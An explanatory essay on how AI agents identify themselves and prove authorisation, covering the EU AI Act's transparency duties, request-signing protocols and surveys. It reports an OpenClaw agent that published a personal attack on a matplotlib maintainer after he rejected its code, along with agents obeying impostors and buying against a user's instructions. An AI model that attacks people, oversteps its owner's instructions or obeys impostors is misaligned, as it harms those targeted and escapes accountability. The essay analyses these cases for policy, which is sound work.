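
| Remedy | What it achieves for an agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The recipient of an email knows that software wrote it | The user may not have wanted the email sent |
| Record of a file's origin | Anyone can check which program made a document | The program may have had no permission to make or send it |
| Bot disclosure law | A third party knows to ask for confirmation from a person | An agent can obey the law and overspend |
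| Detection | A website can stop an agent that doesn't announce itself | The website may turn away a customer's agent along with hostile bots |
| Proof that a person is human | A website knows that a real person opened the account | The person can pass the test and then let an agent take over |

A correctly labelled agent can still exceed its authority. Labels mainly help third parties decide how far to rely on what they read. A hotel clerk who knows that an email came from an agent might phone the guest before cancelling a week's stay, but the label gives the guest no new information.

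California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law deals with deception, so an agent that openly identifies itself as automated complies with it no matter what it buys.

Of the tools used against deepfakes and bots, records of origin come closest to what users of agents need. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made a file, and anyone can check the signature later. That signature shows only where the file came from, but an agent's user needs proof of what she allowed. Signed payment instructions use the same technique to record that permission.

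A newspaper that detects a deepfake can refuse to print it, but a shop that detects an agent may want to serve it, because the agent may be buying for a customer. Detection may also fail. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that an agent working inside a customer's own browser or phone may look exactly like the customer.

### The EU's transparency duties

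Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the most extensive labelling rules now in force. Some of its duties apply to providers and others to deployers, which are organisations or professionals that use an AI system. The dates and exceptions below come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

| Duty | Who has it | In force since | What it means for an agent |
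|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | August 2, 2026 | An agent that emails or phones a person has to disclose that it is an AI |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | Covers what an agent produces for people, but not source code or messages that only machines read |
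| Label deepfakes, and some unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Deployer | August 2, 2026 | Covers a company whose agent publishes a deepfake, but not a private person who does so for fun |

Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU was still drafting common technical standards for the marks when the last grace period ended on December 2, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also reports that Poland's enforcement office, which opened on October 28, was the first national one in the EU to be fully set up.

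The European Commission interprets the duty to inform people as going further for agents than for chatbots. Under its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting." A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people must design it to identify itself whenever that is reasonably likely. An AI label at the top of an email would be enough, but a notice in the terms of service or a hidden mark that only software can read would not.

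The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A court might find that the Act requires an agent to disclose only that it is an AI. Naming the user also reduces her privacy if, say, she has asked an agent to enquire about treatment for an illness.

Even the Commission's reading leaves two large gaps. First, the duty protects people, so it doesn't cover an agent whose messages reach only other machines. It would probably not make Comet identify itself to Amazon's servers. Second, an agent that tells a hotel it is an AI acting for Maria Keller has met the duty even if she told it not to book anything. The Commission mentions a stronger form of disclosure, in which a digital identity wallet would hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and authorisations, but only as an example of what providers could do.

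### What surveys measure

EY's 2026 survey, reported in *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows*, covered both kinds of worry. Of the respondents, 73% feared they would no longer be able to tell what is real from what is AI-generated, and 66% worried about AI systems being hacked or breached. In the full report, about six in ten worried that organisations would not hold themselves accountable when their use of AI did harm. Most respondents also wanted AI output clearly labelled.

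EY says people fear security problems most, although more of its respondents feared losing the ability to recognise fakes. Among Canadians, 71% worried about hacking, which EY (2026) describes as their top concern about adopting AI.

These figures don't show that people fear deepfakes more than they fear agents. The question about hacking covered AI systems in general. The answers have some bearing on agents, since a hacked agent could empty a bank account, but an agent can also misread a date or favour a sponsor without being hacked. Someone could also have a strong fear of fakes and still be happy to let an agent order groceries.

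No study seems to have compared the two worries directly. EY asked the same people about both but published only the totals, so it is unclear whether the people who fear fakes are also the ones who won't let AI act for them. Wheeler and colleagues found that general attitude to AI didn't help predict delegation once they accounted for how much people trusted the agent, which is a weak reason to expect the two worries to be separate.

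An experiment could test better than another poll whether worries about fake content are separate from worries about agents that overstep. Researchers could first ask people how much they worry about each, then offer everyone the same shopping agent, with a clear AI label for half of them and a spending limit for the other half. If the worries are separate, the spending limit should make people who fear overspending more willing to let the agent pay, and the label should have little effect on anyone's willingness.

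### Where the worries meet

A fraudster can use a deepfake to give an agent orders. Suppose a company's payment agent accepts spoken instructions, and the fraudster phones it with a copy of the finance director's voice. The agent has authority to pay suppliers and may be loyal to the company, but it obeys the wrong person. The impostor in the Discord experiment got an agent to obey without faking a voice.

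The company would do better not to treat a voice as permission than to try to detect cloned voices. Both AP2 and ChatGPT Wallet ask the user to approve a purchase on a screen, which a caller with a copied voice can't do. A spending limit would also help, since it applies no matter who is speaking.

Websites have a related problem, because a customer's shopping agent and a hostile bot can both send rapid automated requests from the same kind of data centre. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, explains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that servers receive requests from an intermediary and can't identify the user behind it. If one person abuses a popular agent, the website may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and blocking everyone who uses the agent.

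### How an agent can sign its requests

Any program can copy another's user-agent string, so Web Bot Auth uses a signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. It works like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
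2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the published key from that address and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website applies its own rules to that address, for example by letting the agent in, slowing it down or blocking it.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the key for that address. A website can therefore recognise a visitor it has dealt with before, and an impostor can't use a well-known agent's name. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A badly behaved operator can also abandon one address and set up another.

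The simplest valid signature covers the website but not the specific request. Anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. A thief who copied a signature while an agent was looking at fares could pose as that agent to the airline, though he would still need the user's login to buy anything through her account. Agents can prevent most of this by signing more of each request.

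Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, extends the same method to shopping. It adds a one-time code to guard against copying, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains. The agent sends the shop a signed statement that it intends to look at or buy a product. It also sends data that help the shop recognise an existing customer, along with payment details if needed. The shop checks the signature against Visa's register of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

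Visa tells shops in *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* that a valid signature ensures that the request comes from "a trustworthy source". The signature can't ensure this alone, because the shop also relies on Visa to approve agents carefully and remove bad ones quickly. The statement of intent also comes from the agent. If Visa had approved the agent that bought a shirt against its user's instructions, that agent could have signed a valid statement that it intended to buy.

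| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The sender holds the key for a known web address | Who operates the agent, and what the user allowed |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved the agent | Whether the user wanted this purchase |
| AP2's signed payment instructions | The user approved certain limits | Whether those limits express everything she wanted |

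Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes another tool, a "hashed user ID", which is a scrambled code that stands for one account. With it, a website can block a person who abuses a shared agent and keep serving the agent's other users, but it can't tell from the code what they told the agent to do.

Adoption is at an early stage. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around October 12, 2026, about three weeks after Amazon blocked the agent, but *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that few requests carried a signature by the end of October. Honest companies also have mixed incentives to sign, because a signature may get their agent past a website's defences or make the agent easier to block.

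Loosemore therefore advises organisations to check signatures and permissions when an agent presents them, and to protect important actions whoever seems to be taking them. A service could cap the amount, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, send her a receipt and let her reverse a mistake. This is sound advice because it doesn't depend on detecting agents. An airline that asks every customer to confirm an expensive non-refundable fare doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent chose it, as long as the confirmation reaches the person and the agent can't click through it.

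### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

All these methods assume an owner or provider who wants to be identified. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a dispute began when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the agent's code. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this beginner task aside to give new programmers practice.

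The agent, whose owner was unknown, researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him for rejecting its code. It linked to the post in the discussion of that code and later published an apology.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. His count was informal, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised.

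The invented quotations were a problem of fake content, and the ordinary remedies worked because readers knew which publication to blame. Shambaugh says that, by contrast, nobody could be held to account for the agent's actions. He had recognised it as an AI before it attacked him, so he would have learned nothing new from a label identifying it as one.

The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the owner calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the owner usually told it to reply without asking. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the criticism that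 followed only by telling the agent to "act more professional".

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the owner didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh, the person the agent attacked, makes an informed guess that there is a 75% chance the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance a human was posing as an AI. The main evidence is a record of activity that ran day and night for 59 hours, with the attack about eight hours in. That makes it very likely that software was at work, but a person could have sent it one instruction during those hours. The personality file is weaker evidence because it came from an anonymous owner with a reason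 to play down their part.

Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation hardly matters, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is right for future targets, but the explanation matters more for liability. An owner who orders an attack has acted deliberately through software, while an owner who ignores an agent may only have been careless.

It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded its authority. Its owner had told it to blog and to answer people as it liked, and a court might well find that these instructions covered an angry post about a rejected contribution. The safeguards protected only the owner. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's private data safe but left the agent free to publish. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent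 was doing.

A signature from Web Bot Auth would have tied the agent's requests to a web address, but not necessarily to a named person. The EU's duty to disclose whom an agent acts for is closer to what Shambaugh needed. But that duty falls on providers, and an owner who controls an agent's instruction files could tell the agent to leave the name out.

Shambaugh wants rules that identify agents, make their owners traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this. A site such as GitHub could verify owners' names privately and release them only under a court order, which would keep owners traceable while protecting people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The site would still have to find unregistered agents. In this case, Shambaugh couldn't ask for the agent to be shut down until its owner chose to contact him, and the account then went quiet.
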